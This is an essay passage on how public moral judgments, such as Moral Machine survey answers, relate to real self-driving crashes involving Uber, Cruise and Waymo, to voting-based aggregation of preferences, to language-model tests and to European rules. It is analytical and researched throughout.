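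The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. This resembles how a vignette participant divides blame, with the human supervisor first and the company second. But federal rules bar the NTSB from assigning blame, and it lists causes to help prevent future crashes.

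Sheila Polk, the attorney of a neighbouring county, reviewed the case for possible criminal charges because the local office had worked with Uber before. Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and sent the case back for further review. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, LAist reported.

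The outcome fits Awad and colleagues' finding that people blame the human more when human and machine both make mistakes. In an early version of that research, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), the team worried that the public would react too little to such crashes, and that without anger at the machine there would be little pressure to regulate it. After the first fatal Tesla crash, in 2016, attention had turned to an unfounded rumour that the driver was extremely negligent.

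I don't think the Vasquez case is good evidence of that bias, though. She was breaking a company rule against using a phone while driving, and nobody can prosecute software. Polk's letter gives no reasons for clearing Uber, so we can't tell whether she thought the company was less at fault or just harder to convict.

The worry about regulation was partly justified. Arizona withdrew Uber's permission to test after the Tempe crash but had not changed its rules when the NTSB reported 20 months later, so other companies could still test as Uber had. Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, published new guidance in July 2018, and officials told the NTSB that the crash had significantly influenced it.

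### Opinion before and after a death

Three sources compare opinion before and after the early fatal crashes. Fortune (2016) reported surveys that the consultancy AlixPartners ran before and after news of the 2016 Tesla death. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reported polls of American drivers by the motoring association AAA. *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology* (Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues, 2021) used software to classify the sentiment of 1.7 million tweets from the 15 days before and after two crashes in March 2018. One crash killed Herzberg, and the other was a fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot.

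| Crash | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2016 | Aware of self-driving technology | 71–76% | 81–85% |
| Uber, 2018 | Too afraid to ride in a driverless car | 63% | 73% |
| Uber and Tesla, 2018 | Negative tweets about self-driving technology | 14% | 46% |
| Uber and Tesla, 2018 | Negative tweets about Uber | 19% | 30% |

In the 2016 surveys, interest in self-driving cars fell by only about three points, which could easily be sampling error in surveys of about 1,500 people. The rise in fear after Tempe is more convincing, because the margin of error on the change is about four points if AAA polled about 1,000 drivers each time. But 78% had been afraid in early 2017, so the share had already fallen by 15 points before it rose, and even after Herzberg's death it was lower than a year earlier. Pew Research Center's *Americans had concerns about self-driving cars before fatal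 Arizona accident* (2018) notes that a slight majority of Americans were already at least somewhat worried about such cars.

The tweets changed far more than the polls, but they measure something different. A tweet that only reports that a car killed a woman may count as negative even if its writer blames no one. Negative tweets about the technology also rose more than those about Uber, but that doesn't mean people blamed the technology more, since many tweets about Uber are presumably about ordinary taxi rides.

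Online reactions seem to have faded fairly quickly. In *YouTube AV 50K* (2018), a collection of comments on videos about self-driving cars, sentiment dropped sharply in March 2018 and then recovered. Researchers at Safe-D, an American transport-safety centre, found that Twitter discussions of crashes begin and end soon after the crash or a major news event about it.

In 2019, BikePGH, a cycling organisation in Pittsburgh, surveyed people about whether Herzberg's death had changed their opinion of sharing the road with self-driving cars. Ogungbire and Pulugurtha (2023) analysed 726 complete responses in *Does non-motorists' safety perception of autonomous vehicles vary across opinion change*. Of these respondents, 263 (36%) said their opinion had worsened, 442 (61%) said it had not changed, and 21 (3%) said it had become more positive. They were recalling a change from about a year before,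 and about half belonged to BikePGH.

Of the 263 people in the worried group, 94% thought companies should have to disclose their cars' performance and limitations to the authorities, and 59% wanted a 25 mph limit in autonomous mode. Among people whose opinion had not changed, 80% wanted disclosure and 27% wanted the speed limit. Still, slightly more of the worried group approved of testing on the city's streets than disapproved (47% against 40%). The survey can't show whether the crash made people want these rules, because the crash may have most affected people who already distrusted the cars.

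### A pedestrian under a robotaxi

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk and fled. The collision threw the pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard and stopped with the pedestrian underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

Three weeks later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits. In its order on the testing permit, the California DMV (2023) gave two grounds. First, the attempt to pull over suggested that Cruise's cars might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved. Second, according to the order, Cruise met with officials the next day and showed them a video that ended when the car first stopped, without telling them that it had moved again. The DMV learned of the second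 movement from another government agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. It treated the omission as a danger to the public in itself, because the missing information hindered officials in judging whether the cars were safe.

Cruise gave a different account. *Navigating autonomous vehicle crashes* (Testa, Ciacci and colleagues, 2026) quotes a company post saying that its team had "proactively shared information" with regulators, "including the full video". The DMV's allegation also mattered for Cruise's commercial permit because, according to CBS News, the rules the DMV cited for the suspensions included one against misrepresenting safety information.

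Within days of the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless cars everywhere to "earn public trust", Hull and Welch (2023) reported in *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*. In November it recalled 950 vehicles and its chief executive resigned. Waymo, the other robotaxi company in the city, kept its permits, so the DMV was acting against one company's conduct, not driverless cars in general. In *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), the San Francisco City Attorney's office again urged a second state regulator to reverse its approval of unlimited expansion. KQED, a local broadcaster, reported that public opposition to driverless cars had been growing before the suspension.

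Testa and colleagues come closest to measuring how the public assigned blame. They collected 433 comments on Cruise's X posts between October 2023 and June 2024 and sorted them by theme. In early October, 27% of the coded material blamed the automated vehicles, 20% fell under "human's fault", and 18% asked the company for more information. Later that month, the share blaming the vehicles fell to 13% and the "human's fault" share to 10%. By spring 2024 both were zero, and most comments called for better technology or for Cruise to resume and expand.

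These figures narrowly fit the forecast that people blame the machine at least as much as the human. The "human's fault" theme included general claims that people drive worse than machines, so it doesn't measure how many commenters blamed the driver who fled. About 63% of the comments came on just two days in late October, leaving about 160 for the rest of the study, and the percentages for early October must be based on fewer than that. The researchers also report that 59% of comments were positive, but the commenters were people who read Cruise's own posts, and software scored their words against a dictionary, so this figure doesn't show that San Francisco residents forgave the company.

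### Waymo in 2026

In January 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an evaluation after a Waymo robotaxi, which had no human operator in the car, struck a student in Santa Monica, California. The student reported minor injuries. The NTSB opened its own investigation, with Waymo and the city's police as parties. In Tempe, Uber and a human operator had shared responsibility for the car, but in Santa Monica investigators had no operator to consider.

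A death in Dallas that August began much like the Cruise crash. The CBS News headline, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), describes the man as hitting the robotaxi. The wording of vignettes can shift people's judgments, so the wording of a headline might too, although nobody has tested this one.

The official response to Waymo's other problems has mostly been to have them fixed. In June, nearly 4,000 of its robotaxis were recalled after some drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The same month, *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarised a CNN investigation into robotaxis that had disrupted emergency crews or come too close to pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo says its cars are much less likely than human drivers to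 cause crashes with serious injuries. In November, the company was still expanding, even though software fixes had not solved every problem (Hawkins, 2026, *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles*).

### What people objected to

Neither the Tempe crash nor the Cruise crash involved a choice between victims of the kind posed in the Moral Machine, and nothing published about Santa Monica suggests one. In Tempe the software failed to recognise that a person on foot was ahead. Cruise's car could have stayed where it was without leaving anyone worse off. People complained about the failure to recognise a pedestrian, the switching off of a braking system, poor supervision of an operator, the withholding of part of a video, and testing on public roads without enough oversight.

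The Moral Machine's visitors preferred to spare pedestrians who were crossing legally, and legality also came up in Herzberg's case, though in a different way. Investigators recorded that her crossing was unlawful, but they also counted the software's inability to recognise a jaywalker among Uber's failures. NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg wrote separately that she shared responsibility for her own safety, acknowledging that "some may feel this is victim-blaming". Someone can have a preference about whom a car should hit when a death is unavoidable and still expect it to brake for everyone, an expectation the Moral Machine did not test.

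The Santa Monica collision also doesn't test the Moral Machine team's prediction of a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children. The robotaxi hit a student, but there is no sign that it did so to save anyone else.

### No human for comparison

None of these cases offers a comparison with a human who did the same thing. To learn whether people judged Uber's car more harshly than a human driver, researchers would need similar polls and tweets about a human driver who killed a pedestrian in similar circumstances. The Cruise crash involved both a human driver and a machine, but they did different things. The DMV's order doesn't allow a comparison either, because the DMV was deciding only whether Cruise should keep its permit.

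Courts and regulators also answer narrower questions than survey respondents do. A prosecutor needs enough proof to convict, and the DMV must decide whether the cars pose an unreasonable risk from now on. So their decisions can differ from public opinion without either being wrong.

People who read about a real event are not always better informed than people who read a vignette. Within days of the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, police released a dark dashboard video, and many people formed their opinions from it. Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk, who reviewed the case, concluded that the video probably did not show the crash accurately. NTSB investigators who visited the road at the same hour found visibility much better than it appeared in the video.

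These cases are famous partly because officials responded to them. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news coverage. Since the database's editors began recording official responses from developers and operators in 2023, only 5.8% of new incidents have had one. Accountability was no greater when there was an identifiable company to hold responsible, and many incidents drew little or no formal response even when a large technology firm had both built and run the system. The strongest demands for new laws followed incidents with no known maker or operator, mostly deepfakes. The database over-represents incidents that journalists choose to cover, so these patterns may not hold for AI incidents in general. Still, they give little reason to expect that the party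 people blame most in a vignette will be the one held accountable for a real harm.

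## How would such answers be turned into a machine's rules?

An engineer who wants a car to follow public opinion needs a rule, set before any crash, that a computer can apply in a fraction of a second. The most explicit proposal for getting such a rule from vignette answers is *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, which Ritesh Noothigattu, Ariel Procaccia and five colleagues based on the Moral Machine's data. They meant the system as a last resort, for cases where the car can't avoid harm and the law doesn't settle what it should do.

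### From clicks to a choice

First, people choose between pairs of outcomes, as the Moral Machine's visitors did. The program describes each outcome with 23 numbers: one for whether those at risk are passengers or pedestrians, one for whether they are crossing legally, 20 for the count of each of the site's characters, and one for the total count.

In the second step, the program fits a set of weights to each respondent, one for each number. Multiplying the numbers by their weights and adding up the results gives the outcome a score. People don't always click on the outcome they would score higher, so the model allows for chance:

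$$P(\text{chooses } x \text{ over } z) = \Phi\big(\beta \cdot (x - z)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is the person's weights, $\beta \cdot (x - z)$ is the gap between the two scores, and $\Phi$ is the bell-curve function that converts the gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 84% and a gap of 3 gives 99.9%. The program searches for the weights that make the person's actual clicks most probable.

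In the third step, the program averages the weights of all respondents in advance, because a car can't run 1.3 million separate models in an emergency. In the fourth step, the car uses the average weights to score each available outcome and picks the one with the highest score.

### What the team proved and tested

The team proved that picking the option with the highest score amounts to holding a vote. The proof treats the averaged model as a population, in which the probability of each ranking of the options is the share of people who hold it, and applies a voting rule to that population. The theorem covers every rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never makes an option do worse because it gained support, which includes most familiar rules. Under all of them, the option with the highest average score wins or ties for first place, so the designers don't have to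 choose between voting rules. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extended the result to other definitions of one option beating another, including that a majority prefers it. Its conclusion presents this agreement as a justification for the choice.

The theorem is about the averaged model, though, and averaging may have lost information from the individual respondents' models. To check, the team compared the averaged model's choices on 3,000 test dilemmas with a vote among those individual models, estimated by sampling. The two agreed in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten.

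This check can't show whether the separate models were right about the people, because nobody knows what 1.3 million visitors would have chosen in the new dilemmas. The team could test that only on invented voters. When each voter had 10 weights, the fitted weights produced the correct winner 84.3% of the time with 30 choices per voter and 92.4% with 100. With 20 weights and 30 choices, the rate was only 74.6%. Moral Machine visitors made about 14 choices each, and the program had 23 weights to fit.

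The team admits that 14 choices may be too few, and cites later work that improved the predictions by using everyone else's models to inform each person's. Some members also applied the approach to food donations in Pittsburgh, where the voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the models of these voters predicted about 90% of their choices.

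Having so few clicks causes another problem. When a person has made fewer choices than there are weights, some set of weights will usually account for every click. Doubling all those weights always makes the clicks more probable, so the clicks can't determine how large the weights should be. This hardly matters for one person, since the order of the scores stays the same, but it matters once the program averages that person's weights with other people's.

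### Three respondents

Suppose a car must hit either two old people or one young person. Two respondents give 1 point for each life saved and nothing extra for youth. A third gives 1 point for each life saved and 4 more if the person is young.

| | Saving the two old people | Saving the young person |
|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 2 | 1 |
| Second respondent | 2 | 1 |
| Third respondent | 2 | 5 |
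| Average | 2 | 2.33 |

The car spares the young person, although two of the three respondents would save the two old people, because averaging, unlike a majority vote, takes account of how large each person's weights are. If the third respondent had given youth fewer than 3 extra points, the car would have saved the old people.

This choice also disagrees with the benchmark from the team's own test. Converting each respondent's gap into a probability of saving the old people gives 84%, 84% and 0.1%, an average of 56%. Averaging the respondents' weights first gives 37%. Every voting rule that the theorem covers starts from the 37%, so all of them would spare the young person. Their agreement doesn't justify the choice, because the averaging has already decided the outcome.

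Someone could defend that outcome by saying that a person who cares a great deal should count for more than two who care a little. But the program infers large weights from consistent clicks, and a person may click consistently because they follow a simple rule, not because they care more. Other ways of combining the same three people give other results:

| Way of combining the answers | Who survives |
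|---|---|
| Majority vote | The two old people |
| Average the weights | The young person |
| Rescale each person's weights to the same overall length, then average | The two old people (1.50 against 1.07) |
| Take the median of each weight | The two old people |
| Follow one respondent picked at random | The two old people, two times in three |

An engineer could not work out which row to use from any amount of data about what the three respondents think. Whoever writes the software makes that choice, which is a moral decision about whose views count and how much.

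Rescaling stops one person from dominating, but it creates a bias towards the majority. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed a population of two groups, each made up of people who think alike, with everyone's weights having the same length. Even if everyone answers honestly, the minority wins less than its share of the disputes. Their formulas imply that a minority of one-third wins about 30% of the disputes if the groups agree on half of all dilemmas, and 25% if they agree on only a third. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) fitted one model to each country's Moral Machine data, compared ways of combining the models, and found a similar lean towards majority opinion.

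People might also answer dishonestly. Visitors to a website have little reason to exaggerate, but a cyclists' association would if it knew that the answers would set the software in every car. Feffer and his co-authors prove that the majority can always exaggerate enough to cancel whatever the minority reports, so the majority wins every dispute once neither group can gain by changing its answers. Taking medians removes the incentive to lie, but in their model the majority still always wins. Following a randomly chosen respondent rewards honesty and gives the minority influence exactly in proportion to its size, but economists have objected that it leaves too much to chance.

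### Ratings in a simulated robot

*When Robots Say No* used vignette answers in a more limited way. Dmytro Kuzmenko and Nadiya Shvai built a simulator in which a software agent receives safe and dangerous commands and can obey, refuse, ask for clarification or propose something safer. They asked 54 people, most of them young and living in Ukraine, to rate a robot's responses to ten unsafe commands. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 2.84 when the robot obeyed, 6.11 when it refused and expressed concern, and 6.20 when it refused and offered an alternative.

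The paper states that the formulas fitted to these ratings served "only for heuristics and evaluation". One such heuristic, a hand-written policy called Vignette-Gate, used a fitted formula to decide when to refuse and in what style. The reward used to train the learning agents included safety, task progress, trust and small bonuses for refusing well, but not the blame ratings.

The separation was not complete, because the ratings influenced the training in two ways. The reward penalised an agent when the simulated user's trust left a narrow band around 0.70, which is the participants' average trust rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The simulated user's trust and mood, both of which the agents could normally observe, also rose and fell by amounts taken from the ratings. The target of 0.70 depends partly on which responses the researchers wrote, since one in three was unsafe obedience.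 With a second unsafe response that people rated equally badly, it would have been about 0.58. The choice of target probably made little difference, because removing the trust penalty barely changed the agents' performance.

Vignette-Gate caused harm on 24.9% of risky commands, slightly less than the 25.8% for a policy that used only the estimated risk and far more than the 0.5% for a trained agent. It doubled the simulated user's average trust, from 0.26 to 0.52. But the same ratings determined both the policy and the user's reactions, so some increase in trust was to be expected.

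### Testing language models against the averages

Researchers have also given the Moral Machine's scenes to language models and compared the answers with the human averages. Takemoto began this with 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Each model read written descriptions of thousands of crashes and chose between two cases. Takemoto calculated the same nine AMCEs for the model as the Moral Machine team had for people, and measured how far apart the two sets were:

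$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9} (m_k - h_k)^2}$$

where $m_k$ is the model's effect for feature $k$ and $h_k$ the human one. The two GPT models came closest to people. GPT-4 mostly preferred the same things as people, often more strongly, especially people over pets, larger groups over smaller ones and lawful pedestrians over jaywalkers. Unlike people, it slightly preferred to spare the less fit. PaLM 2 slightly preferred to save the smaller group, and when Takemoto asked it for reasons in such cases, it often answered that its choice would kill fewer people.

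Later studies tested more models. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) tested 52 models and found fairly close agreement with human judgments for commercial models and for open models with more than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 model configurations and found that the distance from human judgments shrinks slowly as models get larger. A model ten times larger is about 21% closer to the human averages, so halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially small ones. Size explained only half of the variation, and the sizes of the commercial models are outsiders' estimates.

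A model's answers also depend on how the question is worded, much as people's do. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated an earlier test in which OpenAI's GPT-4o had seemed less utilitarian than a reasoning model. GPT-4o had mostly refused to give advice because the prompt asked "Should I...?" When Himmelreich asked whether the act was morally permissible, all four models in the new test gave utilitarian answers to the trolley problem. On the footbridge problem, the reasoning models tended to be more utilitarian, but they often refused or chose otherwise. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), a study that trained models to hold particular preferences, also reports frequent refusals on the Moral Machine's dilemmas. Its prompts were changed to ask which approach was "more appropriate" for a vehicle, whether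 a human or a computer was driving. A study that counts only valid answers leaves out the refusals, much as the Moral Machine has no record of what its objectors wanted.

Some methods can't test models in the form that people use. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.2 and four other models order moral values consistently, using answers collected between January and April 2026. The test required the probability that a model gives to each possible next word, so the researchers had to leave out Anthropic's Claude and run the others without reasoning. Takemoto's results suggest that reasoning changes the answers.

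Close agreement shows that, over thousands of scenes, the model weighs the nine features roughly as the site's visitors did on average, which it presumably learned to do from human writing. The model could still disagree with people about particular scenes. For example, the human effect for age is 0.49, and a model that spared the young in three scenes out of four, chosen at random, would match it almost perfectly.

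A large distance from the human average doesn't show that a model has gone wrong, either. On age alone, a model that always saved the young would be 0.51 away from that average, and one that ignored age would be 0.49 away. Ignoring age therefore scores about as badly as always favouring the young, although about 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose equal treatment on age when that option was available. The voting system would also score badly. If two groups differ only in age and the average weights favour youth at all, it saves the young every time, so its choices would be more extreme than those of the people whose clicks it was built from.

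### Rules made without a poll

In 2016 Germany's transport minister instead appointed an ethics commission, whose rules the Moral Machine team later compared with its data. A former constitutional judge chaired it, and its members came from law, science, industry and the churches. Its 2017 report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*, sets out 20 rules. One bans distinctions by personal features in unavoidable accidents, including "age, gender, physical or mental constitution", in iMOVE Australia's summary. Another requires a car to damage property if that prevents injury to people. In August 2017 the government adopted a plan to implement the rules, as the law firm Bird & Bird reported in *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

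In the example with three respondents, applying the German rule would remove the third respondent's 4 points for youth, even if all three had given them. The rule would not guarantee the old people's safety, because the commission left open whether a car may sacrifice one person to save two. The voting system would also have to count everyone simply as a person, whereas most of its 23 numbers count specific characters such as girls, elderly men and female athletes.

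The European Union has a similar rule that is binding. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. Where a risk to human life is unavoidable, it forbids the driving system "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". The clause doesn't list these characteristics. They must include age and sex, but they presumably don't include the number of people at risk. This is the 2022 wording, and the Commission has since amended the regulation through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026).

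The German and European rules therefore forbid the choices by age, sex and fitness that people made in the Moral Machine when they had no option to treat everyone equally. The 2022 regulation also forbids a car to put the lives of the people inside it above those of people outside. That seems to rule out a car that always protects its passengers, the kind that respondents in the 2016 surveys said they would rather ride in.

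## Should these judgments guide the values built into AI?

The German commission and the European regulators did not base their rules on majority opinion, and many people would say they were right. If so, why should engineers or lawmakers consult vignette studies at all?

### The case for asking

Lists of principles for AI usually include beneficence, transparency and respect for autonomy. Bonnefon argues that such lists are often not enough, because a machine also needs numbers to determine what it does when two principles conflict. In *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024) give the example of software that moderates online posts faster than people can check its work, and so has to balance free speech against the duty to suppress harmful content.

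Such software has a moral weighting built in, whether or not anyone chose it. Suppose it deletes any post that is at least 80% likely to be harmful. Of ten posts right at that cut-off, about eight are harmful and two are harmless. The cut-off makes sense if removing the eight harmful posts exactly makes up for losing the two harmless ones, which means a wrongful deletion counts as four times as bad as leaving a harmful post up. A cut-off of 50% would treat the two mistakes as equally bad. No list of principles specifies which cut-off is right.

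Computer scientists have proved that some definitions of fairness can't all hold at once, so the designer of a fair algorithm must choose among them. In the experiments that Bonnefon and colleagues review, people wanted university admissions software to admit similar shares of every group, and bail software to raise false alarms equally often for each group. For loans, they preferred a definition that puts the applicants most likely to repay first.

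If nobody asks the public, AI is likely to reflect its builders' preferences. Purcell and colleagues (2025), whose paper Bonnefon summarises, report that AI builders tend to favour different moral values for machines than the public does, partly because the workforce is demographically homogeneous. They suggest that a more diverse workforce would narrow the difference. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) describes an earlier survey, by Jakesch and colleagues, in which the public emphasised safety, privacy and performance, while AI practitioners were more likely to put fairness, inclusiveness and dignity first. The practitioners also rated the values as a whole as less important than the public did.

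These surveys show that the public and practitioners differ, but they don't show that the public has better values. Many people would side with the practitioners on fairness. The public's priorities also vary between surveys. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll and Zhou, 2025), users in four countries chose between AI systems that reflected 11 principles to different degrees. This time fairness was among the users' top priorities, along with privacy and transparency, but preferences varied considerably with culture and the system's purpose.

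Designers also have a practical reason to consider public judgments. In their 2020 reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine team argued that some deaths in self-driving cars are inevitable, but that designers can avoid the kinds that would outrage the public and derail the industry. The team relied on hypothetical choices because nobody could yet observe real customers choosing. Robotaxis now carry passengers, which weakens that reason, but passengers still can't choose the rule a car follows in a crash.

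People whom a machine may harm also have a claim to be heard, whatever the effect on sales. Bonnefon and colleagues write that it is ethical to consider the preferences of those whom a machine might harm disproportionately, and to trust their experience of discrimination. Some studies suggest that groups who fear biased human decisions are the least opposed to letting machines decide, apparently because they distrust the humans enough to take a chance on a machine. A committee that banned the machine to protect these groups might therefore be overriding their wishes.

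### When the majority is wrong

Basing an AI's values on a poll can build in the majority's prejudices. In Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, the transport researcher Noah Goodall objected that the public had suggested some unethical actions, such as putting dogs ahead of criminals. The preference for sparing women was stronger in countries where women fare better, so, as the article points out, a car tuned to local opinion would favour women over men most strongly in the countries that are otherwise the most equal.

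The Moral Machine team replies that surveys can expose a bias as well as transmit it. The team thought visitors who favoured executives in the drawings, but not on the sliders, would probably be unhappy if cars followed their choices in the drawings. But surveys can expose a prejudice this way only if people disown it when asked directly. If most people openly despised a minority, their slider answers would show the same contempt as their choices. Engineers would then need a limit on what a poll may decide, such as the European ban on weighing personal characteristics, and they would have to justify that limit without relying on the poll.

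Even an unprejudiced majority can be mistaken, because people's approval of something doesn't make it right. *Moral Disagreement and Artificial Intelligence*, a conference poster, asks whether AI should aim at mutual acceptance or at moral truth, and compares moral disagreements with two simpler kinds. If passengers want different temperatures in a car, they need a fair compromise. If they disagree about whether the car can stop on ice within 50 metres, they need the truth, and voting won't help them find it. A disagreement about whether the car may swerve into one person to save two might call for either solution.

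People who think moral disagreements call for compromise can treat a good survey as part of the procedure for reaching one, while those who think moral questions have true answers can treat it only as evidence. A large sample adds less to that evidence than it seems to. If each of 1,001 people independently has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time, but if each has a 45% chance, the majority will be wrong equally often.

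MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* summarises a 2025 article by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov. They think that when reasonable people disagree, crowdsourcing gives too little reason to believe the answer is correct and too little political legitimacy to impose it. They make the same criticism of training models on people's ratings or on a written set of principles.

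The legitimacy problem is clear in the Moral Machine. Its visitors were not electing anyone or passing a law, and they could not debate the options with people who would live with the result. A representative sample would solve only part of this problem.

### Rare crashes and everyday risks

Several critics think the vignettes are about the wrong situations. Himmelreich calls extreme cases a distraction in *Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day*. He argues that the hard questions come from mundane situations such as crosswalks, and that a city or society has to agree on the answers because they affect everyone in it. Basl and Behrends note in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that the debate has focused mostly on how to program cars for accidents, when it should also cover how the cars deal with human drivers and how they affect people's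 jobs.

Trolley-style vignettes leave out everyday decisions about risk, such as how much room a self-driving car should give a cyclist. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet of cars overtakes cyclists a billion times a year. Passing close would kill 20 cyclists and 5 passengers, while moving further towards oncoming traffic would kill 10 of each. The designers' choice determines whether 25 or 20 people die, and whether passengers bear a fifth or half of the deaths, even though no single car ever has to choose between two people. Visitors to the Moral Machine slightly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers, but that is little help here because they chose between certain deaths, never between small risks.

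Defenders of the dilemmas reply that even rare events can be numerous in total. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* repeats a calculation by Samuel Schwartz. If people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide and a trolley case arises once every 12 billion miles, there will be about 1,000 a year. Cars would then need some instructions for them, but the rate is an assumption. Road crashes already kill more than a million people a year, so a small improvement in how cars handle ordinary risks would save far more lives than a perfect rule for those 1,000 cases.

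The objection applies more to the choice of scenario than to surveys themselves. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) proposes designing for the value conflicts that arise in ordinary traffic. In its example, two of a vehicle's three options risk only material damage, and the third harms a living creature. Researchers could write vignettes about such conflicts, or about the cyclists.

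### First answers and considered ones

People's answers can also rest on mistaken beliefs. Bonnefon and colleagues describe a representative survey in which the median American driver claimed to be in the top 25% of drivers and estimated that two-thirds of crashes would disappear if everyone else drove the same way. Based on these beliefs, respondents demanded that self-driving cars be far safer than the average human driver. A regulator who adopted their standard would block cars that could already save lives. Respondents might well drop the demand if they learned how safe human drivers actually are.

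Bonnefon and colleagues want clear, interactive simulations that let people see what an algorithm would do before they judge it. These would help, but whoever builds them could also influence people's judgments. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*, cite an experiment in which people read advice from ChatGPT about the footbridge dilemma. People were more likely to find the sacrifice acceptable when the advice endorsed it, regardless of whether the adviser was labeled as ChatGPT or a human.

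If people form their moral views partly by talking to chatbots, a later survey will partly measure the values that developers have already put into the chatbots, which makes it circular to use such surveys to match AI to public opinion. Exposure to machines may also change people even when the machines give no advice. According to Bonnefon's summary of another study, people who had been treated unfairly by a machine became more desensitised to wrongdoing than people who had been treated unfairly by a human, and then behaved less generously towards others.

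### Which judgments should a machine match?

Even a survey team that overcame all of these problems would need to decide what to ask about. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) distinguishes three possible targets for a machine's behaviour: the norms for a human in the same situation, the norms for an AI system in that situation, and the norms for a designer who decides in advance what the system will do.

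To see whether these differ, they reused the runaway mine train scenario. In August 2025 they recruited 1,002 American adults through Prolific, with quotas for sex, age and ethnicity, and randomly assigned each to one of four versions. In the first, a repairman was at the switch, and in the second, it was the familiar "state-of-the-art" robot. The third added that company engineers had programmed the robot. The fourth used the same story as the third, but participants judged whether it was permissible for the engineers to program the robot to redirect the train, and whether they should.

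| Whom participants judged | Redirecting is permissible | Redirecting should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its programming mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The repairman and the robot received much the same judgments, as in most of the later mine experiments. Approval fell when the story mentioned the engineers. Chen and Xie conclude that drawing attention to the human designers leads people to apply stricter, more deontological standards.

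The evidence for this is strongest in the comparison between the robot and the engineers on what should happen, where the difference was 13.4 points (p = .001). Compared with the repairman, the engineers scored 8.2 points lower on permissibility (p = .050) and 7.8 points lower on what should happen (p = .058). Both 95% confidence intervals run from about zero to 16 points. Chen and Xie tested ten pairs, and only the 13.4-point difference would survive a strict Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 cut-off by the number of tests. The word "markedly" in their abstract suits that difference but is too strong for the others.

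The engineers and the programmed robot received nearly the same judgments. This suggests that participants changed their answers because they were reminded that somebody had programmed the robot, and that it mattered little whether they were judging the robot or its makers. Every real robot has makers, so the version that doesn't mention them gives people less complete information. Chen and Xie warn that if designers match judgments made without any mention of the makers, people may find the robot's behaviour inappropriate once they learn that someone programmed it. That is a good reason to prefer judgments that people still hold when they know this.

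An engineer who simply followed the majority in this dilemma would get the same result with any choice of target, because most participants in all four versions thought redirecting was permissible and should happen. The choice would matter if opinion were more evenly split, or if the system took the size of the majority into account.

The wording of the question also matters within each target. Of the 333 participants who called redirecting the train impermissible, 89 said that it should happen anyway. Chen and Xie suggest that people may see a tragic choice as both obligatory and forbidden, because the duty to save lives overrides the ban on killing without cancelling it. An engineer would still have to program the system either to redirect the train or not to.

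### Why mentioning the engineers might matter

Chen and Xie offer two explanations. The first, which they call institutionalisation, is that participants object to a standing rule. A repairman who throws the switch makes one terrible decision, whereas engineers who program the sacrifice set a policy for every future train. The second, delegated action, is that participants object to giving a machine such a decision at all, which resembles the aversion that Bigman and Gray found.

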